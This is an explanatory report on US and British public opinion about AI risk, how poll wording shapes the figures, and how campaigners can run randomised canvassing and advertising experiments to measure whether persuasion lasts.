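# Persuading the public about AI risk: what messaging and canvassing achieve, and how long it lasts

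## Public opinion on AI and what a campaign can change

Campaigns on AI risk try to change what ordinary people think and do about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some of these dangers are immediate, such as lost jobs, chatbots that harm children, and data centres that push up electricity bills. The most extreme claim is that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. The best-known attempt to publicise that claim came in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, got several hundred researchers and executives to sign a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

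Political scientists have spent decades running experiments on advertisements, leaflets, phone calls and doorstep conversations, mostly around elections and contested issues such as immigration. They have learned a good deal about how far each method shifts people's views and how quickly those views shift back. Hardly any of that work concerned AI, though much of it probably applies to campaigns about AI.

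### Four targets

A campaign to change public opinion on AI can have any of four goals. It can try to change belief in a risk, meaning whether people think AI could do a certain harm and how likely they think it is. It can try to win support for a policy, such as a law that makes companies test their systems before release. It can try to raise salience, which is how high people rank AI among the problems they care about. Or it can try to get people to act, such as by signing a petition, calling a legislator, donating or voting.

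People's beliefs about AI risk often don't match the policies they support or the political action they take. Someone can think it quite likely that people will lose control of AI and favour every safeguard in a poll, but still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. Someone else can attend every meeting against a local data centre and dismiss the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

Salience matters most to campaigners who want laws. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that when the public does not rank an issue highly, elites and institutions largely decide what happens, whatever the public would prefer if asked. Two of the paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise people on AI, so they have a stake in the conclusion. If the paper is right, a campaign could persuade nearly everyone to support a policy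 and still not get it enacted.

### Support for safeguards is already broad

The United States seems to be in roughly that situation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from 10 and 11 June 2026. AIPI asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. In five questions, respondents chose between two approaches, and in the other three they said whether they supported or opposed a single proposal. The remaining respondents in each row of the table were not sure.

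| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
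| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| National-security testing of the most capable models | 59% | 23% |

Even the weakest wording gets majority support. Responses differ little by party on the main safety items. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

Support was higher still in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults that the polling company Verasight conducted on 18 and 19 June and published in July. In it, 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, 89% favoured making companies disclose their safety tests, and 80% favoured letting the federal government block a risky release.

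Verasight found 89% support in the same month that none of AIPI's eight oversight questions got more than 78%. The proposals differ somewhat, but a good part of the gap probably comes from how the polls handled people with no opinion. On mandatory testing before release, AIPI found 71% for, 13% against and about 16% unsure. Excluding the unsure raises support to roughly 85%. Verasight's published scale on disclosure has four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, with no "not sure" option.

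Many people say they are unsure when a poll gives them that option. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in a safety dispute between the government and an AI company, 35% said they were unsure. When it asked whether people trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. So the support is wide, but much of it comes from people who have not thought much about the subject.

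### How wording and sponsors move the numbers

The clearest demonstration is a pair of AIPI questions about local data centres, which worded the ban identically but offered different alternatives to it. The ban was chosen by 57% of voters when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but by 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems would be subject to safety standards and job protections. Support fell 19 points because the second alternative was more attractive, though nobody had argued with these voters between the questions or told them anything new about data centres.

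Support for a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depends even more on the alternative offered. Voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. A headline could cite this survey to claim either that nearly two thirds of voters want to halt advanced AI or that only about a fifth do.

Agree-or-disagree questions can also overstate support, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them (survey researchers call this acquiescence). AIPI's highest figures come from three such questions. In one, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the statement left out any possible drawbacks. In another, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control over it. The third statement, with 84% agreement, combined a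 belief (the risk of losing control of AI is serious) with a policy (Congress should ensure someone addresses it). People who thought the danger unlikely but still wanted Congress to look into it had no way to say so.

Pollsters can also raise a headline figure by combining answers. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, from summer 2025, 85% of adults were "concerned" about the loss of human oversight. That total includes 31% who were extremely concerned, 27% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Without the "somewhat concerned" group, it would be 58%.

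AIPI reports a margin of error of ±4.2 points and Verasight ±2.8, but these figures cover only chance variation in who was sampled. Gallup (2026) warns that question wording can also introduce error or bias into its results, and no formula gives the size of that effect.

Sponsors also affect polls this way, usually without falsifying anything. Whoever pays chooses the questions, the alternatives and the number that goes in the press release. If AIPI's survey had been commissioned by a group fighting a data centre, the group could have truthfully announced that voters want a ban by 57% to 21%, while a developer could have announced that they accept the project by 47% to 38%. AIPI's headline is that voters prefer binding standards to either extreme, which is a fair reading of its data, but its choice of options made that reading possible. To its credit, AIPI published the full wording and printed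 both data-centre results side by side.

JUST Capital (2026), a non-profit that rates large companies, asked whether AI needs more oversight than social media received, and 59% of the public agreed. That is 30 points below Verasight's figure for independent review. JUST Capital's question compares AI with a particular precedent and Verasight's doesn't, so the gap doesn't show that the two samples disagree.

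For someone planning a campaign, the safest reading is that most Americans lean towards safeguards under every wording tried here, but that the exact percentage depends as much on the wording as on people's opinions.

### Worry about AI has been rising anyway

The public agrees less about the risks of AI than about the need for rules. According to TechSpot (2026), Pew found in late June that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. AIPI asked a similar question earlier that month and found 56% concerned and 18% excited. Its middle option was "totally neutral" rather than equally concerned and excited, which may explain some of the gap in the share who were excited.

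People are more evenly spread when asked to weigh AI's harm against its good. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% said AI does more harm than good, 9% said more good than harm, and 52% said about equal amounts. They agreed much more about jobs, with 79% expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 7 in 10 on a similar question in March.

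These beliefs are about AI in general or about work, so we can infer little from them about whether people expect a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which the public thought catastrophic risks from AI were unlikely.

General worry about AI also seems to have shifted without much help from campaigns. Pew's "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021. Gallup's "more harm than good" share rose from 31% to 39% in the last year, but it was 40% in 2023, so part of the rise is a return to an earlier level. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47%. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues' *AI* (2026), a report on a survey of 2,055 adults in Britain, also found that attitudes had grown more negative over three years.

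Campaigners will welcome this shift, but a campaign that runs while opinion is already moving will look effective whether or not it is.

### Separating a campaign's effect from the trend

Take a real figure. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that the share of US workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose by seven percentage points in a year, to 27%. A percentage point is the unit for subtracting one share from another, so a rise of seven points to 27% means that the share a year earlier was 20%. (In relative terms that is an increase of 35%, which sounds a good deal more dramatic and describes the same thing.)

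In an invented example, an advocacy group spent the year sending workers a video about AI and jobs, and worry among recipients rose from 20% to 31%. Most of that 11-point rise might have happened without the video, because worry was rising among workers generally.

To find out, the group needs to set up a comparison before it sends anything. A computer randomly picks half of a list of workers to get the video, and the other half get nothing or a video about something unrelated. This random assignment makes the two halves alike, on average, in age, occupation, politics, what they read, and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Both halves also live through the same news events that year.

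Suppose the share of the video group who worry about their jobs rises from 20% to 31% over the year, and the comparison group ends the year at 27%. The difference of 4 percentage points between the groups is the treatment effect, meaning the change due to the video, subject to chance differences between the groups. The other 7 points of the video group's rise are due to other things that happened that year.

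Comparing people who chose to watch a video about AI taking jobs with people who didn't wouldn't reliably show the video's effect, because those who chose to watch were presumably worried already. The polls in this section have no randomly assigned comparison group, so they can show what people think and how opinion is changing, but not that any message caused the change.

### AI ranks low when people name problems themselves

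The longest-running American measure of salience is an open-ended question that Gallup asks regularly: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup sorts the answers into categories. In autumn 2026, 26% of respondents named government and 17% named the cost of living, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. AI has no category of its own, and 1% named the nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology.

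In other recent surveys, AI also ranked below other public concerns. Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026), a newspaper round-up of polls before the November congressional elections, reports an open-ended Pew survey from October in which the economy came first and government ethics second with 9%, so AI can have had at most 9%. An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries across Europe and the US. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

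In Punchbowl News' April survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of senior congressional staffers put AI or data centres among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

Other polls, however, suggest that many people consider AI an important issue. In a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). A September poll by Emerson, also in Vanguard's round-up, found that AI regulation was among the more important factors in Americans' voting decisions.

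These results conflict less than they seem to, because the pollsters asked different questions. Public First let people pick several concerns and asked about the years ahead. Emerson asked about a set of issues it had chosen, while Gallup gives no list and asks about today. Many people seem to consider AI a serious issue when a pollster raises it, but very few seem to think of it unprompted. AIPI's respondents seem to expect this to change, since 74% said AI would become a more important political issue.

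The open-ended question is the harder test, and it is probably closer to what voters have in mind on an ordinary day. Answers to it are also spread across many issues. If the top category gets only 26%, a rise for AI from 1% to 4% would be large, while a 3-point change in support for safety testing would barely be worth mentioning.

### Where there is room to move

Support for safeguards has the least room to rise because it is already at 89%, and the remaining 11% are presumably the hardest people to persuade. Support is lower on AIPI's less popular wordings, and many of the people who don't support those are unsure. But the 19-point swing on data centres suggests that existing support could also fall once opponents offer a more appealing alternative or start to talk about costs. A campaign that works on policy support in 2026 is mostly protecting the support that already exists, and it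 should test its messages against opponents' likely arguments.

How much a campaign can change people's beliefs about AI depends on the belief. Persuading Americans that AI will eliminate jobs is a waste of money when 79% already think so. A campaign could do more to persuade them of the severe risks. It could also do more to strengthen their concern, since fewer than a third were extremely concerned about losing human oversight.

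Salience has the most room to grow of the things polls measure, since it starts from almost nothing, but it is uncertain whether a campaign can raise it. AI has to compete with the cost of living, which people notice every time they shop, and the clearest jump in attention so far followed news events. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

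There is also a great deal of room for more people to act, but polls are a poor guide to how much, because telling a pollster you oppose something takes far less commitment than attending a planning meeting. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement. Devlin and colleagues found that many people in Britain have acted privately, by deliberately limiting their own use of AI tools. Public action may be most likely over data centres. EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72% opposed one in their community, and Vanguard reports Pew figures in which 59% disliked political leaders who supported one locally.

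A campaign's choice of target also determines what it should measure. If it evaluates an advertisement by asking people whether they favour safety tests, nearly everyone will say yes, whether or not they saw the advertisement, so the answers won't show whether it worked. An open question about the country's problems, or a petition people can sign, could reveal a difference between those who saw the advertisement and those who didn't.

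## Designing a test that can show a lasting effect

Suppose an advocacy group wants to know whether a ten-minute doorstep conversation makes people take AI risk more seriously, and whether they still do six months later. Randomly assigning people to the conversation is easier than measuring its effect, because most of them won't come to the door, many who do will ignore any later survey, and some who respond will guess what the canvassers hoped to hear and say it.

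Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, describe a way to handle most of these problems that a small organisation could afford. They tested it in Los Angeles in 2015, on a campaign in which volunteers went door to door to build support for legal abortion. The same steps would work for campaigns about AI.

### From the voter list to the last survey

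The researchers used the public list of registered voters in neighbourhoods that had voted against wider access to abortion. They mailed 42,624 of these voters an invitation to an online survey, and 1,982 completed it. The survey came from the University of California, Berkeley, the volunteers came from the Los Angeles LGBT Center, and most of the questions had nothing to do with abortion, so voters had little reason to connect the survey with a volunteer's later visit. Otherwise, some might have given the answers they thought the volunteers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. If an AI campaign surveys people under its own name, sends its own canvassers and then surveys the same people again, its results will partly reflect politeness.

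Surveying people before canvassing them also saves effort. Fewer than one in ten Americans typically answer a telephone pollster, so a campaign that canvasses first and phones later cannot measure the effect of most of its conversations. In Los Angeles, about 80% of the people whom volunteers reached completed the next survey, because all of them had already answered one.

The first survey records each person's opinions before canvassing begins. Broockman and colleagues asked more than a dozen questions about abortion and combined the answers into a single score, because answers to any one question vary from week to week even when the underlying opinion doesn't. Earlier answers, together with details such as age and party, explained 81% of the variation in the later score, compared with 41% to 70% for single questions. Adjusting for these predictable differences cut the statistical uncertainty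 of the result by more than half.

Asking people about a subject beforehand could change how they respond to a message about it. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston examined experiments conducted within surveys and concluded that measuring opinion both before and after the message makes the estimated effect more precise without changing its size. This may not hold when a canvass takes place some time after the first survey. Broockman and colleagues concede that a survey can make people more attentive to a subject afterwards, an effect that seems more likely for AI catastrophe than for abortion, which voters had heard about for decades.

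The researchers assigned people at random only after this survey. They sorted voters with similar views into sets and randomly split each set between two groups, so that both groups began with nearly the same spread of opinion. One group would get the conversation about abortion and the other a placebo conversation about recycling.

At the door, the volunteer confirmed who had answered and marked that person as reached before starting on either subject. After several rounds of attempts, the volunteers had reached 699 people, or 35%. The researchers emailed these people a survey a week after the canvass, and 566 answered. Five weeks after the canvass, 555 answered a second survey. Five weeks is a short time over which to measure lasting change, but the researchers already had the email addresses, so another survey at six months or a year would have cost little more than about $5 per respondent.

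The abortion conversations seem to have changed nothing. Averaged over both surveys, the effect was −0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread), and the researchers could rule out a positive effect larger than about 0.05. They find this somewhat reassuring, because voters who were trying to please the volunteers would have pushed the result upwards. But this is only one study, on a subject where most people made up their minds long ago. People with no settled view of AI may be more likely to give the answers they think the volunteers want.

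### People who never open the door

A canvass has two treatment effects, and it matters which one a campaign quotes. The effect of assignment is the difference in average outcomes between everyone picked for the AI conversation and everyone picked for the comparison group, including people who never came to the door. The effect on those reached is the effect of assignment divided by the contact rate, the share of people picked whom canvassers spoke to.

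If canvassers reach 30% of their list, and worry about AI ends up 1.5 points higher across the whole list, the effect on the people reached is 1.5 ÷ 0.30 = 5 points. Someone deciding whether to try to reach another 10,000 voters should use the 1.5-point figure and expect 150 more worried people rather than 500.

Dividing by the contact rate is valid only if the canvass had no effect on the people it missed. *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded* (Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers, 2016) analysed a 2008 canvass for Barack Obama in Wisconsin, in which volunteers reached about 20% of voters but left a leaflet wherever nobody answered. Dividing by 20% would attribute any effect of the leaflets to the conversations.

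Comparing only the people canvassers spoke to with the whole comparison group would be simpler, but it would bring back the selection bias that random assignment removed. Bailey and colleagues point out that voters who already liked Obama may have been more willing to talk to a volunteer who was obviously campaigning in October of an election year.

A low contact rate also makes a test much more expensive. In an example from Broockman and colleagues, researchers want to detect a 5-point effect on the people they talk to. They would need about 3,200 survey responses if they could reach everyone. If they reach only 20%, the average effect across the whole group shrinks to 1 point, and they need about 80,000 responses. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect one fifth as large needs 25 times as many responses. At the example's prices, the cost rises from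 $20,800 to $520,000.

The placebo conversation avoids most of this. Nickerson (2005), in *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments*, adapted it from drug trials, where the comparison group takes a sugar pill. Canvassers try to talk to both groups, so researchers can see who in each group answers the door and leave everyone else out of the analysis. They then use the views of people who had a chat about recycling to estimate what those who heard the message would have thought without it.

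Nickerson's example is a canvass in Denver before the 2002 primaries. Rain cancelled two days of work, few volunteers came on the others, and the canvassers reached 17% of the people they tried. Among those reached, turnout was 48% for people encouraged to vote and 39% for people encouraged to recycle, a 9-point effect with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 4 points. The other method compares turnout in the voting group with turnout among people nobody visited, then divides the difference by the contact rate. It gave an effect of about 13 points with a standard error of 10, which could easily be the result of chance.

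A placebo conversation must appeal to the same people as the real one and have no effect on the opinion under study, and the same kinds of people must drop out afterwards. Nickerson imagines testing a political documentary with *Shakespeare in Love* as the placebo. The romantic comedy won't change anyone's politics, but the people who sit through it may be quite unlike those who sit through the documentary. Recycling would probably be a suitable placebo topic for an AI canvass, but the electricity use of data centres would not, because talking about it could change what people think of AI.

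A test of leaflets sent by post can measure only the effect of assignment, because nobody can see who opens the envelope, whereas canvassers can see who opens the door. Online advertising has a rough equivalent of the placebo. According to *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022), when an advertisement wins the automated auction for space on a user's screen, Meta shows it to users in the treatment group and holds it back from users in the control group, then polls people from both. The match isn't perfect, because control users qualify for the poll even if they never scrolled far enough to see the space, so people who scroll fast may be over-represented among them.

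### People who stop answering

Suppose canvassers reach 100 people in each group, and 50 in each are worried about AI. The AI conversation changes nobody's mind, but it annoys ten of the unworried people, who don't answer the next survey. Of the 90 who do, 50 are worried, or 56%. If everyone in the other group answers, 50% of them are worried, so the campaign appears to have a 6-point effect that is entirely due to people dropping out.

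Bailey and colleagues studied a canvass for Obama in Wisconsin that began with 56,000 voters, 12,442 of whom were later interviewed by telephone. They found that a visit from a volunteer made people who seldom voted less likely to answer the later survey. Among the people who did answer, those assigned to a visit were 3.4 points more likely to have voted in 2006, two years before the canvass. Anyone who had studied turnout among these respondents alone would have wrongly concluded that the canvass raised it. Bailey and colleagues caught the error because official records show who voted, but a study of worry about AI would have no such records to check.

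The first survey provides the best check for unequal dropout. If the people still answering after six months gave similar answers at the start in both groups, it is less of a worry. Checking that both groups lost the same number of people isn't enough, since one may have lost sceptics and the other enthusiasts. Giving the control group a placebo conversation about something like recycling helps, because both groups get a visit, but hearing that AI could kill everyone may still put more people off answering later surveys.

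Even when dropout is equal in the treatment and control groups, it can distort the result because the people who remain are unusual. In a separate national test of the survey method, Broockman and colleagues found that 59% of online respondents had a college degree, compared with about 34% of registered voters in a standard academic survey. If education makes people harder to persuade, as some theories predict, a test on such an educated group will understate the effect on the public.

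When people are surveyed repeatedly, they may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which would make an effect look more durable than it is. Researchers can check for this by randomly choosing some participants to skip the early follow-up and answer for the first time at six months.

### How many people an AI-risk canvass would need

The power of a test is the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

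n = 2 × (2.8)² × (1 − R²) ÷ d²

Here d is the standardised effect (the treatment effect divided by the standard deviation), and R² is the share of the variation in later answers that earlier answers explain. The 2.8 is 1.96, which limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, plus 0.84, which gives 80% power.

An effect of d = 0.1 is about 5 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. Without a first survey, R² is zero and the formula gives 1,568 people per group. If earlier answers explain 60% of the variation, 627 per group are enough. Earlier answers explained 81% in the Los Angeles study, but opinions about AI are probably less settled than opinions about abortion, so it would be unwise to count on that much.

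In a test with a placebo, canvassers have to reach 627 people in each group. At a contact rate of 30%, that means assigning 627 ÷ 0.3, or about 2,090 people, to each group. Without a placebo, the comparison must include people the canvassers never reached, which dilutes the measured effect, so each group needs 627 ÷ 0.3², or about 6,970 people.

| Before dropout | With a placebo | Without a placebo |
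|---|---|---|
| People assigned to each group | 2,090 | 6,970 |
| People canvassers must try to reach | 4,180 | 6,970 |
| People to survey afterwards | 1,254 | 13,940 |

Canvassers using a placebo have to visit both groups, but they still make fewer visits in total whenever the contact rate is below half. The placebo reduces the number of surveys even more, because researchers don't need to follow up with anyone who didn't come to the door.

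Dropout increases the required sample further. If 80% of the people reached complete the follow-up, about 2,610 people per group, or 5,225 in all, must complete the first survey. At the response rate in Los Angeles, recruiting them would take roughly 112,000 letters.

The figures so far are for detecting the effect soon after the conversation. If half of it remains after six months, d is 0.05, and detecting it with the same power takes four times as many people, about 2,510 per group instead of 627. A test with 627 per group would detect the remaining effect less than a third of the time, so the campaign would probably report that the effect had worn off when half of it was still there. To find out whether an effect lasts, a campaign has to plan from the beginning for the smaller later effect and for the extra dropout by then.

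### Before-and-after studies, self-reported change and focus groups

Many organisations can't afford such a test and usually run a cheaper before-and-after study, asking the same people for their views before and after a message, with no comparison group. Some studies of AI-risk messages use this design. As with the invented video about AI and jobs, researchers can wrongly attribute a change to the message when it came from the news or from participants guessing what the researchers want.

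The problem gets worse over longer periods. A conversation might raise worry about AI by 8 points, and the effect might disappear completely within a year. If worry across the country rises by 7 points in that year, participants will still be 7 points above where they started. The study will seem to show that almost 90% of the effect lasted, although none of it did.

Another cheap method is to ask people directly whether something changed their minds. During the 2017 Senate race in Alabama, a pollster asked 575 voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, the Republican candidate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that these voters mostly meant that they supported Moore anyway. People often answer a question about change by giving their current opinion, and they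 also tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. If you ask an audience whether a film made them more worried about AI, the people who were already worried will be the most likely to say yes.

Graham and Coppock compared such answers with the results of randomised experiments. The self-reports pointed in the opposite direction to the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects other details of the paper but repeats this figure. Some of the mismatches may be due to chance, because the experimental estimates were uncertain. But asking people for their present view, and then what they would have said if they had never heard the information, gave the wrong direction in only 3 of the 20. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* reports a test of both wordings on a new COVID variant, in which 39% were "more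 concerned" under the usual wording and 17% under the alternative. The alternative is an improvement, but it still relies on people's beliefs about their own minds, which can be wrong.

Focus groups provide even weaker evidence of an effect. A handful of people discuss a message with a moderator, hear one another's reactions, and give the message far more attention than they would at home. There is no comparison group, and one confident speaker can sway the others. Focus groups are useful for finding misunderstandings, for example that people think "alignment" refers to car wheels, and for collecting phrases that a campaign can then test properly.

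### A checklist for claimed results

- Did the researchers choose the comparison group at random, before anyone got the message? If not, the result can't establish an effect, however many people took part.
- Could participants tell that the survey and the message came from the same people?
- Does the figure cover everyone assigned, or only those reached? If only those reached, look for the contact rate and for how the researchers identified similar people in the comparison group.
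- How many people dropped out of each group, and did those who stayed hold similar views at the start?
- When was the last measurement? Meta's polls go out 4 to 48 hours after the advertisement, so they can't show whether an effect lasts a month.
- How wide is the range of uncertainty? "No significant effect" in a small test may be compatible with a useful effect.
- Did the researchers fix the main outcome and the analysis in advance? They should also adjust only for things measured before assignment, since the message may have affected anything measured later, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design* warns.
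- Who held the data? In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, some of the co-authors came from the partner organisation, and only the academics had access to the data. An academic affiliation is no guarantee either: *Science* retracted a celebrated canvassing study by LaCour and Green in 2015 after LaCour failed to produce his original survey data.

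## Advertising, mail and short canvassing

Campaigns usually try to reach many people through advertisements, leaflets, phone calls and short canvassing, in which someone delivers a message on the doorstep in a minute or two. Researchers have tested all of these in American elections, with poor results for candidates in general elections and better results for ballot measures, where citizens vote directly on a law. How these findings apply to a campaign on AI risk therefore depends on which of the two it resembles.

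### Near-zero effects in general elections

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on real campaigns. Contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of about zero on which candidate people supported. Their best guess is that a campaign persuades one voter in 800, and they think the evidence allows for at most one in 175.

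Few of those experiments measured the effect of face-to-face contact precisely, so Kalla and Broockman ran nine more studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. The canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most to them, then explained how the candidates' records related to it. Other voters got a placebo conversation. In the experiments measured within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, and the margin of error rules out an effect larger than about 2 percentage points.

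Poor canvassing probably doesn't explain the result, because the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor. Kalla and Broockman think the main reason is the party label, which most voters can already use to choose a candidate. By the last weeks of a campaign, voters have also heard from the news whatever arguments they care to remember.

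They found a few exceptions. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote to those who agreed with it, telling them that their Republican senator did not consistently share their view. Many hadn't known this, and the letters changed some votes. In North Carolina in 2016, leaflets against the Republican governor seemed to win over black voters and put off white ones. The canvassers learned this only from an experiment, and then took many white voters off their lists. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, report that targeting guided by experiments added 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. They also warn that the exceptions could be statistical flukes.

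An AI group could copy the Oregon letters by surveying voters to find those who want safety testing, then telling them that their senator voted against it. But most voters never answer the survey.

Campaign contact was better at getting people to vote than at changing how they voted. Working America raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 percentage points, and Kalla and Broockman estimate that canvassers gain more votes by mobilising supporters than by trying to persuade people. This may be good news for AI campaigns, which have plenty of supporters who do nothing, although calling a legislator about AI isn't a habit in the way voting is for many people.

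### Primaries, ballot measures and early contact

Campaign contact has larger effects when voters can't rely on party labels. It raised support for the campaign's side by about 3 points on average in ballot measures, and by around 4 in primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party. The figure for primaries is much less certain because it comes from only a handful of studies. More than half of the estimates for ballot measures come from one study of mail, which found effects ranging from roughly zero to just under 3 points across twelve measures.

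In North Carolina, the canvassers also left leaflets about a non-partisan election for the state's Supreme Court. Support for their candidate rose by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 9 points, with a plausible range of 1 to 17 points. Some people may have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey.

Early contact can work in general elections too, but the effect doesn't seem to last until the vote. Kalla and Broockman found four experiments in which researchers measured an early effect and later checked whether it had lasted. The table gives the effect on support for the candidate in percentage points.

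| Contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured nearer the vote | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio senator | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

All four early effects are statistically significant, but none of the later ones are. Most of the later estimates are individually too imprecise to prove that the effect disappeared. In Ohio, the margin of error extends to nearly 6 points, so the whole effect might have survived. Texas provides the strongest evidence of fading, because its later estimate rules out effects above about 2.5 points, less than half of the original effect. It would also be an odd coincidence for all four experiments to show the same drop if the effects had not faded.

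### The Texas television experiment

The Texas advertisements supported Governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues persuaded the campaign to let them randomise when and how heavily it advertised on television, within a budget of about $2 million for television and radio (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011).

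*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the randomised-trial research centre J-PAL, describes the design. The advertising ran for three weeks in January across 20 media markets (areas that receive the same television stations). In 18 of them the researchers randomly chose the starting week, so markets where the advertisements had not yet started served as a comparison group. Interviewers phoned a new sample of voters every day and asked whom they supported without mentioning the advertisements.

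Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the advertisements aired, and 6 points higher at the heaviest volume. A week later the effect was −0.17 points. (Kalla and Broockman's table uses a slightly higher estimate of the immediate effect.) Radio advertisements had no significant effect.

If the campaign had polled only while the advertisements were on air, it would have concluded that it had gained about 5 points. A campaign on AI risk that surveys viewers the day after a big advertising push could also mistake a brief gain for a lasting one. The effect may have faded quickly partly because the advertisement, which showed sweeping landscapes while Perry said he was proud of Texas, gave people little to remember. The effect of an advertisement that taught viewers something new about AI might last longer, but a campaign would need a second, later survey to find out.

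### Similar effects on different audiences

An advertisement with a small average effect could still have a large effect on some people, which would make targeting worthwhile. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for such effects during the 2016 presidential election. Over 29 weeks, they ran 59 experiments in which 34,000 people watched either one or two of 49 real campaign advertisements or, for comparison, a car insurance advertisement.

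The advertisements moved opinion of the candidate by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one person in 20 moving up one step. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. The largest positive result in any week was 0.43 points, according to *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects several figures without changing the conclusions.

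With 59 experiments, a few will show large effects by chance. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only the significant results, readers would have seen four large effects and invented theories to explain them. An AI group can make the same mistake when it tests a dozen videos on a dozen audiences and reports that one worked very well on young fathers.

These experiments measured the immediate effect of one extra advertisement during a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, so they can't show what a whole campaign achieves. Participants also had to watch the advertisement, which viewers at home can ignore. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested political advertisements under real conditions, showing them on screens 1.1 million times. They measured actual vote shares in each precinct and again found only a small effect.

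### Testing messages before spending money

Campaigns can still gain something by choosing better advertisements. In message testing, a survey company randomly assigns people to see different advertisements or none, then asks everyone the same questions. Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns paid one company, Swayable, to run these tests during the 2018 and 2020 elections.

Hewitt, Broockman and others later analysed the company's complete archive of tests, covering 617 advertisements, so campaigns couldn't hide the failures. The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives the standard deviations of the true effects around those averages as 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points, correcting the first from 1.5.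 This fits with the previous finding that effects vary little. Half a point is tiny in absolute terms, but large relative to an average of 1.2.

Nobody seems able to pick the better advertisements without testing them. Hewitt and his co-authors checked whether features such as tone, messenger, emotion and the use of facts predicted which advertisements worked. None did so reliably, and features that helped in 2018 often failed in 2020. Some of the usual advice is also hard to apply. Research assistants barely agreed on how "pushy" each advertisement was, with a reliability of 0.22 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

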